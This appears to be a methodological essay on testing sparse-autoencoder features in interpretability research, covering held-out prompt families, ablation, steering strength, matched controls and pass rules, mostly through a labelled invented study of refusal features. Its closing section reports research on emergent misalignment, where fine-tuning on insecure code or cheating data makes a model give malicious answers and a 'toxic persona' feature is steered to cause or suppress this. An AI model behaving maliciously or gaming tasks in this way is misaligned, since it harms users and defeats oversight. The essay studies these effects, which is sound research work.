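A language model run without random sampling returns the same activations and output whenever it receives the same prompt, whereas a brain scanner's readings vary slightly each time. If ablating a feature lowers the average log-odds of declining by 0.32 on fifty questions, it will do so again on the same fifty. This repeatability doesn't rule out noise that could affect which feature is selected.

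That is correct for a claim about those fifty questions only. But the researchers want to know about questions on invented people in general, and the fifty they wrote are a sample. The measured effect on question $i$ is $\Delta_{ij} = \delta_j + e_{ij}$, where $e_{ij}$ is how far the effect on this question departs from the average, $\delta_j$. Each $e_{ij}$ is fixed once the question exists, but the values that enter the study depend on which questions the researchers happened to write. Perhaps several of their invented surnames sound Czech, and a feature for Czech names scores high because of this. Another fifty names would have raised a different feature's score.

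Exact causal effects vary considerably between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the effects of altering individual connections inside GPT-2 without approximation and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For such a connection, fifty prompts give a standard error of about 7% of the mean, so strong effects are not in much doubt. Features whose effects are near zero on average but not on individual prompts are more likely to mislead, because a search through many of them will find some that appear to have an effect only because of which prompts were sampled.

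Méloux and colleagues also resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new data sets, and repeated the entire search for important connections on each. Across three models and three tasks, two searches shared on average about 56% of the connections found by either. The search used gradient approximations and cut-offs, which magnify small differences, so this figure doesn't measure variation between prompts alone. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that researchers should report confidence intervals for intervention results, because a single number can reflect the finite sample and the choices made in the evaluation.

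### What more items cannot remove

More discovery items reduce the inflation. With 5,000 pairs, the best of 16,384 chance scores corresponds to only 0.06 standard deviations instead of 0.57. Testing on fresh items removes the inflation at any sample size, because errors in the new items are independent of the selection. But neither remedy removes a cue that every item in the family shares. On the discovery condition, a feature's measured difference has three parts:

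$$\bar{D}_j = \kappa_j + q_j + \bar{e}_j .$$

Here $\kappa_j$ is the feature's response to the concept, $q_j$ is its response to the cue, and $\bar{e}_j$ is the average error from the particular items. Adding items or writing new ones of the same kind changes only $\bar{e}_j$, which shrinks as the number of items grows. If a feature that responds to unfamiliar names differs by 1.5 standard deviations between the two sides of the contrast, its expected difference is the same with 50 pairs, 5,000 pairs, or new pairs about other invented people.

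Work on circuits suggests that variation between items and variation between kinds of wording need different remedies. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish changes in a discovered circuit caused by drawing new prompts of the same kind from those caused by rephrasing. Their improved search method substantially reduced the first. They trace the second to the model itself, since prompts built on different templates tend to activate different circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits overlapped more on average across paraphrased prompts (80%) than across resampled data sets (56%). But they paraphrased only two of their three tasks, so the averages aren't directly comparable, and high overlap between paraphrases isn't evidence that a cue they share is harmless.

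Ablating the feature on new items doesn't reveal the cue either. If the model declines to answer partly because it detects unfamiliar names, ablating the feature that detects them will make it less likely to decline on any new set of invented people. That effect would be real, and a well-run test should detect it.

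## What a held-out family adds to held-out items

Researchers can expose a cue that every discovery item shares only if the test data differ from the discovery data in more than the specific items. They can change the wording, family, language, task or model, and each change supports a different claim.

### Ways to split the data

In this table, a feature passes if ablating it lowers the log-odds of declining by at least an amount that the researchers fixed beforehand.

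| What is new in the test | Example | Claim that a pass supports | What else could explain a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Other invented chemists, same question | The effect holds for questions of this kind, beyond the ones in the discovery set | Any cue that all the items share |
| Wording | "Tell me Orsola Tennick's birthplace" | The effect does not depend on one template | A cue in the content, such as the unfamiliar name |
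| Family | Equations with an unknown variable | The effect extends to a different kind of unanswerable question | A cue that both families share |
| Language or task | Invented people in Polish, or a yes/no question about whether the model knows a person | The effect extends to that language or task | A cue that survives the change |
| Model | The chat version of the same model, or another developer's model | The related model responds to the same direction, or the other model has a similar feature | Any cue in the prompts, if they stay the same |

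The rows run roughly from small changes to large ones, but a large change doesn't include the smaller ones. Translating a question into Polish changes almost every token, but the name Orsola Tennick is as unfamiliar in Polish as in English. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering unknown and invented entities towards "familiar" lowered a model's refusal rate from 73% to zero. In Polish, random directions of the same length never produced a refusal but destroyed the output. This is good evidence for an effect in a second language, but it doesn't test questions without names. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a feature must preserve both a specific contrast and the effect of the intervention to support a claim of transfer between languages, and that similar geometry in the two languages is not enough.

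Claims about other models raise a further problem because, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, it is unclear what would count as the same component in two models. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and so are the features in an SAE. Trott proposes five ways in which components might correspond: by what they do, where they sit, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, and how they are arranged in weight space. In nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at similar points in training, but their positions varied more. Testing a feature on an unrelated model therefore usually means repeating the search there, which tests the search method more than the original feature. But a chat model starts from the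 base model's weights, so researchers can try the original direction in it unchanged.

### The argument from a missing cue

The case for a new family rests on three premises:

1. In the discovery condition, the concept always occurs together with the cue.
2. The new family contains the concept without the cue.
3. Ablating a feature that responds only to the cue has no effect where the cue is absent.

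If ablation does change the model's behaviour on the new family, it follows that the feature responds to something besides the cue.

Suppose one feature responds to unfamiliar names and another to unanswerable questions. Both have an activation of 5 on questions about invented people, and each unit of activation adds 0.25 to the log-odds that the model declines to answer. Ablating either feature therefore lowers the log-odds by 1.25 on the original fifty questions and on any fifty new ones about invented people. On the equations, the name feature is inactive, so ablating it changes nothing, but ablating the unanswerable-question feature still lowers the log-odds by 1.25.

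Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. In their example, sentiment and topic always change together in the data, so no method that learns from those data alone can recover either one separately. With evidence only from the invented people, "responds to unfamiliar names" and "responds to unanswerable questions" belong to one equivalence class, and evidence from the equations separates them.

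Zero-ablating a feature has no effect on inputs where the feature is already inactive, but mean-ablating it can change the model's computation. For example, if the reference value is a name feature's mean over questions about invented people, mean-ablating that feature on an equation switches it on.

The argument also fails for steering, which can activate the feature where the cue is absent. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used steering to make Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a famous player. Steering with the name feature might well make the model decline equations too. A feature that passes a steering test on a new family may therefore still respond only to the cue.

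Failure on a new family is harder to interpret than success. The feature may respond only to the cue, but the model might also use other features to recognise unanswerable equations, or compensate for the ablated feature. The test may have too few items. The equations may also not contain the concept, in which case the second premise is false.

### How much a pass is worth

Real families rarely remove a cue completely, and tests make errors, so a pass is better treated as evidence than as proof. Suppose that a feature which responds only to a cue has a probability of 0.3 of passing on a new family, and that a general feature has a probability of 0.8. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of the general reading by

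$$\frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx 2.7 .$$

Three independent passes multiply the odds by $(0.8/0.3)^3 \approx 19$. A failure multiplies them by $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$, a factor of 3.5 in favour of the cue. Two passes and one failure therefore multiply the odds by only about 2.

The final odds also depend on the starting odds. The discovery ranking favours strong cues as much as strong concepts, so the researchers might start at 4 to 1 for the cue, which gives a 20% chance that the feature is general. One pass raises that chance to 40%, and three passes raise it to about 83%.

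Passing on held-out items from the discovery family barely changes these odds. Both kinds of feature should pass with nearly the same probability, say 0.95, so each pass multiplies the odds by about 1.

### A cue that the test families share

The figure of 19 to 1 assumes that the three results are independent for a cue feature. They aren't if the same cue appears in all three families, which could easily happen in the invented study. To stop the model from answering from memory, the researchers would probably make up the bridge in the passages that lack the answer. The missing contract might be with a made-up company, and questions about recent events might mention people who became known only after the training data ended. A feature for unfamiliar names would then be active in three of the five held-out families, and ablating it could lower the odds of declining in each. Putting the same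 invented bridge in both versions of an item doesn't prevent this, because ablation still removes the name feature's effect on the unanswerable version.

If the cue is certainly present in all three families, a cue feature passes as often as a general one and the three passes are worth nothing. Even a small chance of this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the test families share the cue, in which case a cue feature passes each with probability 0.8, and a 90% chance that they don't, in which case it passes each independently with probability 0.3. The factor for three passes is then

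$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.1\times 0.8^3+0.9\times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.0755}\approx 6.8 .$$

Five passes would give a factor of about 9.4, compared with 135 if the results were independent. Adding more families can't raise the factor above 10, because the researchers can't rule out the 10% chance that they all contain the cue. Testing on one family known to lack the cue is more useful than testing on several that might contain it.

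Before the test, researchers can therefore list the cues they suspect and check each family for them. Equations and false presuppositions contain no unfamiliar names, so they provide most of the evidence that a feature isn't just responding to such names. They would help less in ruling out other cues. In the passages, equations and missing attachments, the unanswerable version is always shorter because something has been left out. A feature that responds to short prompts would not rank highly on invented people, where both versions have the same length. But if researchers used missing attachments for discovery, the feature could rank highly there and then pass the test on passages and equations.

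### Which effect the claim is about

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their estimand, meaning the exact quantity that would answer their question. For a feature $j$ and a family $F$, a natural estimand is the average effect of ablation on items of that family:

$$\tau_j(F)=\mathbb{E}_{i\in F}\,[\Delta_{ij}] .$$

Testing on fresh questions about invented people estimates $\tau_j(\text{people})$, and testing on equations estimates $\tau_j(\text{equations})$. The claim that a feature "makes the model decline questions it cannot answer" doesn't specify $F$, so readers may take it to cover families that nobody tested.

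A claim can also go too far by answering a higher-level causal question than its evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues describe this problem using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association, such as activations that predict refusal, supports only the claim that refusal can be read off those activations. An intervention supports the claim that editing them changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the edited part is the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Adding held-out families widens the conditions an interventional claim covers but doesn't raise its level, so a feature that passes on all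 five families could still be one of several mechanisms behind the same behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that 53.5% used language readers could take as a higher-level claim than the method supported. The share fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These figures are rough, because language models did the rating and agreed only moderately with one another. Joshi and colleagues also noticed that papers extended findings from one distribution of prompts to untested ones.

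Researchers could avoid testing every family if they knew when an effect carries over. This is the subject of transportability, a branch of causal inference that Joshi and colleagues recommend to the field. It asks which differences between two settings could change an effect, and whether one can correct for them. As in attribution patching, the effect of zero-ablation on an item is, for small activations, roughly

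$$\Delta_{ij}\approx -\,a_{ij}\,g_{ij},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the feature's activation and $g_{ij}$ is the rate at which the log-odds of declining rise with it. To carry an effect from people to equations, researchers would need reason to think that both quantities stay about the same. Activations are easy to record on the new family, but they don't reveal $g_{ij}$. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that separated invented from real entities very clearly pushed the model away from refusal, and removing it left the model's predictions essentially unchanged. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question whether anyone can predict, before making an edit, which prompts it will work on. For now, the families have to be tested.

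### Choosing the families

Researchers also have to decide whether the families share a concept before they see the results. Otherwise, supporters of the feature could count success on equations as confirmation but dismiss failure by saying that an equation with too little information is different from a person nobody has heard of. Researchers can write down a definition and ask people who haven't seen the results to apply it, or take the categories from an existing benchmark such as AbstentionBench. They also need to check that the model declines a reasonable share of the unanswerable items in each family, because ablation can't reduce a behavior that the model doesn't show.

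What counts as a held-out family depends on the claim. As Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, a control must preserve whatever the claim treats as constant. A feature for a grammatical distinction should still apply when the words change, but a feature for one particular word need not. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature that separates honest from dishonest answers in one data set might equally deserve the label "formal" if the honest answers there are also the formal ones. They regard the label as a property of the feature together with the contrast, and recommend testing it on contrasts that separate the two concepts.

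The model may have no single representation of unanswerable questions and instead handle each family differently. In that case, no choice of definition would produce a general feature, but the test would still show how far each candidate's effect extends across families.

Even if the families share the concept, they may not represent other families. Trott points out that researchers want to generalise to a population of models but study a few convenient ones, and have no agreed idea of a representative sample. The same applies to families of prompts. The five held-out families in the invented study are ones that came easily to mind, so a pass on four of them doesn't mean that the feature would pass on 80% of all the ways a question can be unanswerable. Drawing five at random from a long list that someone else compiled would give a fairer estimate, though still a rough one with so few.

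Researchers must also decide how much the held-out families should differ from the discovery condition. A close family, such as invented towns, will probably contain the same cue. If a cue feature passes there with probability 0.7 and a general feature with probability 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds that the feature is general by only 1.3. But a failure divides those odds by 3, because a general feature should rarely fail such an easy test.

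A question with no agreed answer, such as whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven, is at the other extreme. A cue feature might pass with probability 0.1 and a general one with only 0.15, since the question may not belong to the concept at all. A pass then favors the general feature by only 1.5 to 1, and a failure is almost no evidence either way. The most useful families clearly contain the concept and clearly lack the cue, whether or not they look very different from the original.

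### A worked case: features for known and unknown entities

The study by Ferrando and colleagues shows how much these distinctions matter, because they tested their features more thoroughly than most studies do, and in several ways. They collected 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models to complete facts about them. They classified an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

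Their rule of choosing features by their worst score across the four types amounts to

$$j^{*}=\arg\max_{j}\ \min_{t}\ s_{j}^{\,t},$$

where $s_j^{\,t}$ is feature $j$'s difference in firing frequency between known and unknown entities of type $t$. A feature that responds only to obscure film titles can't win under this rule. The rule therefore provides real evidence of generality, and with thousands of entities per type, chance can explain little of it. But it can't remove a property that all four types share, and every item in all four is a name.

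Ferrando and colleagues found that steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature made it refuse almost every question, while steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when they edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. The steering questions concerned entities from the test split, which were not used to choose the features, so the analysis was not circular at the level of items. But the features were chosen using all four entity types, so the results support claims only about other players, films, cities and songs.

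Several other checks went beyond the test split:

| Check | What was new | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the chat model | Version of the model | Refusals | Nearly all questions refused |
| 283 songs released after the training cutoff | Reason the model lacks the facts | Activation | In Gemma 2 2B, unknown-entity feature active on 53%, known-entity feature on 6% |
| Forty generated sentences about apps, companies, landmarks and fantasy realms | Type of entity | Activation | Examples, with no overall rate |
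| "Are you sure you know…?" | Task | "Yes" against "no" after steering | Less inclined to say yes about known entities |
| Repeating the search in Llama 3.1 8B | Model and features | Activation and steering | More refusals with the unknown-entity feature, but no fewer with the known-entity one |

The move from base to chat model is the most impressive of these. Ferrando and colleagues found the features using SAEs trained on the base model, and the same directions changed refusals in the chat model, which had been trained further. The new songs are valuable because they were labeled "unknown" by release date, whereas in the main data "unknown" meant that the model had answered wrongly. But they are still songs with unfamiliar titles, and the check recorded only activation.

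Only the forty sentences introduced new types of entity, and Ferrando and colleagues did not intervene on them, so none of the checks tested an intervention on a new family.

They did directly test one possible cue, token predictability, because unfamiliar names consist of tokens that are hard to predict. On ordinary web text, the correlation between activation and the token's probability was at most 0.067 across three models, and they concluded that predictability couldn't explain the features. The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B supports this conclusion, with a correlation of zero to three decimal places. The evidence is weaker for the known-entity feature, which had the correlation of 0.067. That feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature this rare can have a tiny correlation even if the tokens on which it is active are much more predictable than the rest. If it is treated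 as simply on or off, the difference would be nearly 0.9 standard deviations.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined both features on the same four types. In a test set of 800 entities, the unknown-entity feature still separated the two groups, with a higher value for a random unknown entity than for a random known one about 75% of the time. Steering with it raised the share of questions the model declined, out of 400, from 33% to 79%. But this steering adds a vector about twice as long as the activation vector and pushes the feature far beyond its natural range. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value at the end of the entity's name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2.

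They also swapped the feature's values between 148 matched pairs of questions about known and unknown entities. Giving the known entity the unknown one's value reproduced 12% of the natural difference in declining to answer, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither result was clearly different from zero. Each swap changed the feature at only one token, so the test may miss a contribution spread over several. Still, the results suggest the model depends on this feature less than the steering results imply, even on the families used to choose it.

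Whether the missing families matter depends on what researchers claim the feature detects. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as recognising entities, and caution that this may be specific to recalling facts. An unfamiliar name is part of that concept, so the natural held-out families are other types of entity, such as companies or landmarks. If the claim is that the feature detects questions the model can't answer, the name is only a cue, and the test needs families without names. Researchers could begin by recording the feature's activation on the equations. If it is zero on every token, zero-ablation would change nothing there.

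## Intervening on the held-out families

Before the final test, the researchers in the invented study have fixed a candidate feature, a steering strength and an outcome measure, and they have five families they have not yet used. On each of these families, they check that the feature is active, ablate it, steer with it, repeat both edits with control features, and measure what else the edits change.

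### Activation and ablation

For each family, the researchers first record the share of unanswerable questions that activate the feature on at least one token. If the feature is inactive on nearly all the equations, the hypothesis has failed for that family, because the model must decline those questions through some other mechanism.

Where the feature is active, they edit the original activation vector, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested sets of features with an equivalent procedure: encode the vector, set the chosen features to zero, decode, and add the original error back. To measure how ablation changes the logits, it instead compared runs on the edited and unedited reconstructions, both without the error. This comparison is fair, but it measures the effect on a model already running on reconstructed activations,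 and that model may decline different questions from the original.

The reference value $r$ determines what the ablation removes. Suppose the feature has an activation of 5 on unanswerable equations and 2 on answerable ones, and each unit adds 0.25 to the log-odds of declining. Zero-ablation lowers the log-odds on an unanswerable equation by 1.25. Setting the activation to 2, its mean over the answerable equations, lowers them by 0.75. The feature adds the other 0.5 on both kinds of equation, so that part doesn't help the model tell them apart.

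Mean-ablation also disrupts the model less when a feature is almost always active, because zero would be an unusual value for that feature. The choice hardly matters for a rare feature, because its mean is close to zero. For example, a feature that is active on one prompt in a thousand, with a typical activation of 5, has a mean of 0.005 over all prompts. The invented study uses zero-ablation for its main test because it also used zero-ablation to choose the shortlist, and it reports the mean-ablation results alongside.

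### Steering where the feature is silent

Zero-ablating a feature changes the log-odds of declining by approximately $-a_{ij}\,g_{ij}$, and steering with a small strength $s$ changes them by roughly $s\,g_{ij}$, where $g_{ij}$ is again the rate at which the log-odds rise with the feature's activation. The steering estimate does not depend on the natural activation $a_{ij}$. For example, a feature for unfamiliar names is inactive on the equations, but if $g_{ij}$ is 0.25 there, steering with a strength of 5 raises the log-odds by about 1.25. The later layers may turn the feature's direction into a refusal whatever the question is about, even if the earlier layers never produce that direction on equations.

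Steering therefore tests whether the later layers respond to the direction, while ablation also tests whether the model supplies the signal.

| Ablation lowers the odds of declining | Steering raises them | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature on this family |
| Yes | No | The model uses the feature, but more of it adds nothing |
| No | Yes | The later layers respond to the direction, but the feature is silent here or other features compensate for its loss |
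| No | No | No sign of a causal role at this strength and sample size |

Ablation shows that the feature is necessary only in a weak sense, because the model may still decline most of the questions after the feature is removed. Steering shows that the feature is sufficient only in combination with whatever else the prompt activates.

Many studies suppress a behaviour by steering with a negative strength, which differs from ablation. Subtracting 10 from a feature whose activation is 2 leaves a contribution of −8 along its direction, although natural activations are never negative. A behaviour can disappear after this edit even if the model wasn't using the feature to produce it.

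### Fixing the strength

The sign of a steering effect can depend on the steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examined a Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", with twelve responses to each of eight questions about the model's identity.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

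Disclaimers become rarer when the feature is suppressed at −500 and also when it is amplified at +500, so the first test alone would suggest that the feature supports disclaimers and the second that it opposes them. A prediction about the sign of the effect therefore needs to include the steering strength. In the same experiments, the effect of a feature about metaphysical questions seemed to reverse at +1000, but 89% of the responses at that strength were loops or strings of unrelated words.

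A steering strength also has to be judged against the length of the activation vector it is added to. At the layers in that study, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A strength of 100 would be about 6% of the average length in Qwen and nearly three times the average in Llama. The researchers in the invented study set the strength to 5, the feature's median activation on the discovery items, after checking on the tuning set that responses stayed coherent. This keeps the edit close to values the feature takes naturally. Che and Li found that steering in this range affected refusals much less than strong steering did.

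### Control features

Any large enough edit can change a model's answers, so the researchers need to know how often ablating some other feature would lower the odds of declining by the same amount. Random features from the whole SAE make poor controls because most of them are inactive on any given prompt. Better controls are active on the same items as the candidate, on about as many tokens and with similar activations. Since every feature's direction has length one, matching the activations and the number of tokens also matches the size of the edit.

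*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares removing selected features with removing random ones. In one task, Gemma 2 2B had to learn from its prompt which label went with which trigger words. On prompts that the intact model answered correctly, removing nine features from one SAE lowered accuracy to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine features, matched for frequency and strength of activation, left accuracy at an average of 93.6% across twenty sets.

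With 20 controls, a candidate that is no different from them has a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest effect, or just under 5%. With fewer controls, that chance is at least 5%.

Controls for steering can match the length of the added vector exactly, but random directions can still degrade the output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared joint suppression of three features with random directions that changed the length and angle of the activation vector by about the same amount. Joint suppression filled ordinary answers with placeholder codes, which appeared in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 under random directions. However, the random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third.

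Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the edit, produced no placeholder codes in 360 responses. They caused obvious breakdowns more often, in 8 to 54% of responses, compared with 4% for the original three. The controls therefore showed that the placeholder codes were specific to the original three features, but did not show the same for damage in general. In the invented study, the comparison with controls has to use the log-odds of declining because the hypothesis is about those log-odds.

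### Damage to other outputs

An intervention that damages the model can appear to produce the predicted effect. Ablation might seem to reduce refusals when it has only made the model produce nonsense, which isn't a refusal. Steering might seem to increase refusals if graders count every response that isn't a direct answer as declining, since that would include nonsense. Graders therefore need a separate category for incoherent responses, and they shouldn't know which responses come from an edited model.

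Automatic checks for incoherence can miss degraded text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* steered the disclaimer feature at +500, and a standard detector for loops and very short outputs found no failures. But word variety had fallen to 46% of its normal level, and only 12 of 96 responses passed a stricter test that allowed no repeated five-word sequence and required varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

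The invented study also measures accuracy on the answerable version of each item and on 200 unrelated tasks, such as recipes and short summaries. If ablation makes the model worse at all of these, its effect on declining is probably not specific.

### A pass rule

Each held-out family has 100 unanswerable questions. The researchers generate 20 responses to each question before and after the edit, and count the number $k$ that decline. Since $k$ is sometimes 0 or 20, they estimate the log-odds as $\ln\frac{k+0.5}{20-k+0.5}$, which is always finite. A family passes if zero-ablating the candidate meets four conditions:

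1. **Sign:** the average change in the log-odds of declining is negative, with a 99% interval that excludes zero.
2. **Size:** the reduction is at least 0.4, which cuts the odds by about a third.
3. **Controls:** the reduction is larger than that of every one of 20 matched control features, and at least 0.3 larger than their average.
4. **Damage:** accuracy on answerable questions and unrelated tasks falls by no more than 3 percentage points, and the share of incoherent responses rises by no more than 2.

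The general claim passes if at least four of the five families pass and none shows a reversed effect, meaning a 99% interval entirely above zero. The families that pass must include the equations and the false presuppositions, which contain no unfamiliar names. The intervals are 99% rather than 95% because all five shortlisted candidates are tested. Steering results appear in the report but don't count towards a pass, because a feature that responds only to the cue could produce them.

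The number of families determines how strict the rule is. Under the invented probabilities used earlier, a general feature passes in each family with probability 0.8, and a cue feature with probability 0.3. If the results are independent across families, the chances of passing in the required number of families are as follows.

| Families required out of five | General feature passes | Cue feature passes |
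|---|---|---|
| Three | 94% | 16% |
| Four | 74% | 3% |
| Five | 33% | 0.2% |

Requiring all five would reject most general features. Requiring three would let through about one cue feature in six, which is a lot when most candidates are cue features. Four is a reasonable compromise, although a cue that several families share would raise the values in the last column.

In these invented results, one candidate had a larger effect than all 20 controls in the four families where its effect was negative, and damage stayed within the limits in every family.

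| Family | Questions on which the feature is active | Change in log-odds (99% interval) | Average change for controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that lack the answer | 94% | −0.85 (−1.12 to −0.58) | −0.10 | Pass |
| Equations | 81% | −0.52 (−0.77 to −0.27) | −0.04 | Pass |
| Recent events | 90% | −0.71 (−0.98 to −0.44) | −0.12 | Pass |
| Missing attachments | 77% | +0.44 (+0.17 to +0.71) | −0.06 | Reversed |
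| False presuppositions | 72% | −0.58 (−0.85 to −0.31) | −0.21 | Pass |

The reversal in the missing-attachment family rules out the general claim, even though a simple count and an average would both support it. The other four families pass, including both that lack names, and the average over all five is −0.44. Someone who steered with this feature to make the model more cautious might make it more likely to invent the contents of a missing contract. The researchers can report that ablation makes the model less likely to decline in four families, listing them by name, and more likely in one. They can't exclude missing attachments afterwards as a different kind of problem, because they had already decided that missing files belonged to the concept.

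The steering results can help explain the reversal. Since activations are never negative, an increase in the odds of declining after ablation implies, in the small-edit approximation, that $g_{ij}$ is negative on missing attachments. Steering should then lower those odds. If steering raises them instead, the approximation has failed, perhaps because the feature was suppressing another one that promotes refusal more strongly. Either explanation is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on families that were not used to form it.

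### Effects without a stable sign

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this protocol on multiple-choice questions. They used two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and eight datasets covering common sense, science, medicine, fact-checking and other subjects. Their outcome measure was the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters. They split the original questions roughly 60/20/20 into discovery, validation and test sets, and presented each question in three templates and several answer orders.

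They looked for features that predicted wrong answers, small margins or uncertainty, then filtered out those that seemed to track the format. Four scores measured how strongly a feature depended on the correct letter, the template, the order of the answers, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected features with any score above the 80th percentile of the features tested in the same setting. This filter and requirements on frequency and consistency reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. They ranked these and kept features whose directions pointed strongly towards the correct or the wrong letter, which left 55 for intervention.

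On the test questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited one feature at a time and kept the reconstruction error. They set the feature to zero or to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. Across edits to the question and the answer options, the selected features changed the margin by 0.187 on average, ignoring sign, compared with 0.146 for random active features. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.014 to 0.067. At the final token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect.

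The controls were not exactly matched for activation frequency or edit size. After adjustment for these and other differences, the advantage was 0.021, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.048. The advantage remained clear only for edits to the answer options.

Few edits changed the model's answer. When the answer was wrong, 0.189% of edits to the selected features corrected it, compared with 0.058% of edits to random features. This threefold difference overstates the advantage of the selected features, because several of the five edits often corrected the same answer. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, while the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 combinations. The combinations with a correction made up 0.17% of all those tested for the selected features and 0.14% for the random ones. The selected features also turned 36 correct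 answers into wrong ones, so they produced no net improvement.

This is because the effects varied in sign. For edits to the question, the average absolute change in margin was 0.158, but the average signed change was only 0.002 because increases and decreases cancelled out. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found no clear evidence that the selected features kept the same sign across templates and answer orders more often than random features did. The change in margin also grew steadily with steering strength in only 52% of combinations. These features would pass a rule that required only an effect larger than the controls', but not one that required a particular sign.

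A comparison with HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding features linked to hallucination, shows why controls should match the candidate's activation frequency. At the final token, HalluSAE's features changed the margin by 1.76 on average, eleven times as much as the selected features did. But the typical HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with 0.13% for the selected and random features, and nearly all the HalluSAE features failed the format filter. They didn't correct errors at a detectably higher rate.

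Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested features on new questions from the same eight datasets they had used for discovery. They ranked features by combining evidence from all eight and required support from at least two. This left no dataset for an independent test, as with the four entity types of Ferrando and colleagues. To hold out a family, Nourbakhsh and colleagues could repeat the search on seven datasets and intervene on the eighth. The templates and answer orders had also appeared in discovery, so unfamiliar formats can't explain the unstable signs. They tested each feature on the prompts where it was most active, up to ten per setting, so its effect on a typical prompt is probably smaller.

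### How consistent one feature's effects are

The log-odds of declining reduce an effect to one number. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compared the whole pattern of changes in the model's output. For each prompt $i$ on which a feature is active, let $\mathbf{v}_i$ list the changes in the logits of all possible next tokens when the feature is removed. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

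$$C_j=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{v}_k).$$

The score is 1 if ablation always shifts the logits in the same direction, whatever the size of the shift, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. Suppose that in the invented study ablation shifted the logits in one direction in four families and in exactly the opposite direction in the fifth. One prompt from each family gives ten pairs of prompts. The shifts have the same direction in six pairs and opposite directions in the other four, so the score would be (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

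The study applied this measure to three SAEs of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,632 features that were involved in recalling which country a city is in and had enough data to judge, only 25 had effects that followed a single shared direction. Between 14 and 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some simpler pattern, usually with effects spread over several directions. Of 239 features active when the model copied words or applied rules from its prompt, only three had effects that followed a single shared direction.

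The 239 features include the sets whose removal sharply lowered accuracy, so a low score doesn't mean that a feature is unimportant. A feature that helps the model copy a word must make "apple" more likely on one prompt and "car" more likely on another. Refusals should be more uniform, because they tend to open with the same few words. The invented study could calculate the score using only pairs of prompts from different families. A high score would suggest that ablation has similar effects across families. If the score is low but the log-odds change similarly, the model may be refusing in different words, or the feature may also affect other parts of the output.

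### Persona features

Steering has been used to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on many datasets and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after. They found a "toxic persona" feature that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering the original model toward this feature produced malicious answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed them.

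They ranked features by how much their activation rose, on average, across nine models fine-tuned on obviously incorrect data. There was apparently one model for each of the eight advice domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, and one for insecure code. They steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. In the main results, the kinds of fine-tuning data had the following roles.

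| Fine-tuning data | Role in the search | Test of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously incorrect advice | Used to rank them | Steering and activation |
| Insecure code | Apparently used to rank them | Steering and activation |
| Subtly incorrect advice | None | Activation |
| Mixtures of correct and incorrect data | None | Activation |
| Cheating on programming tasks | None | Activation |
| Human-written answers | None | Activation |

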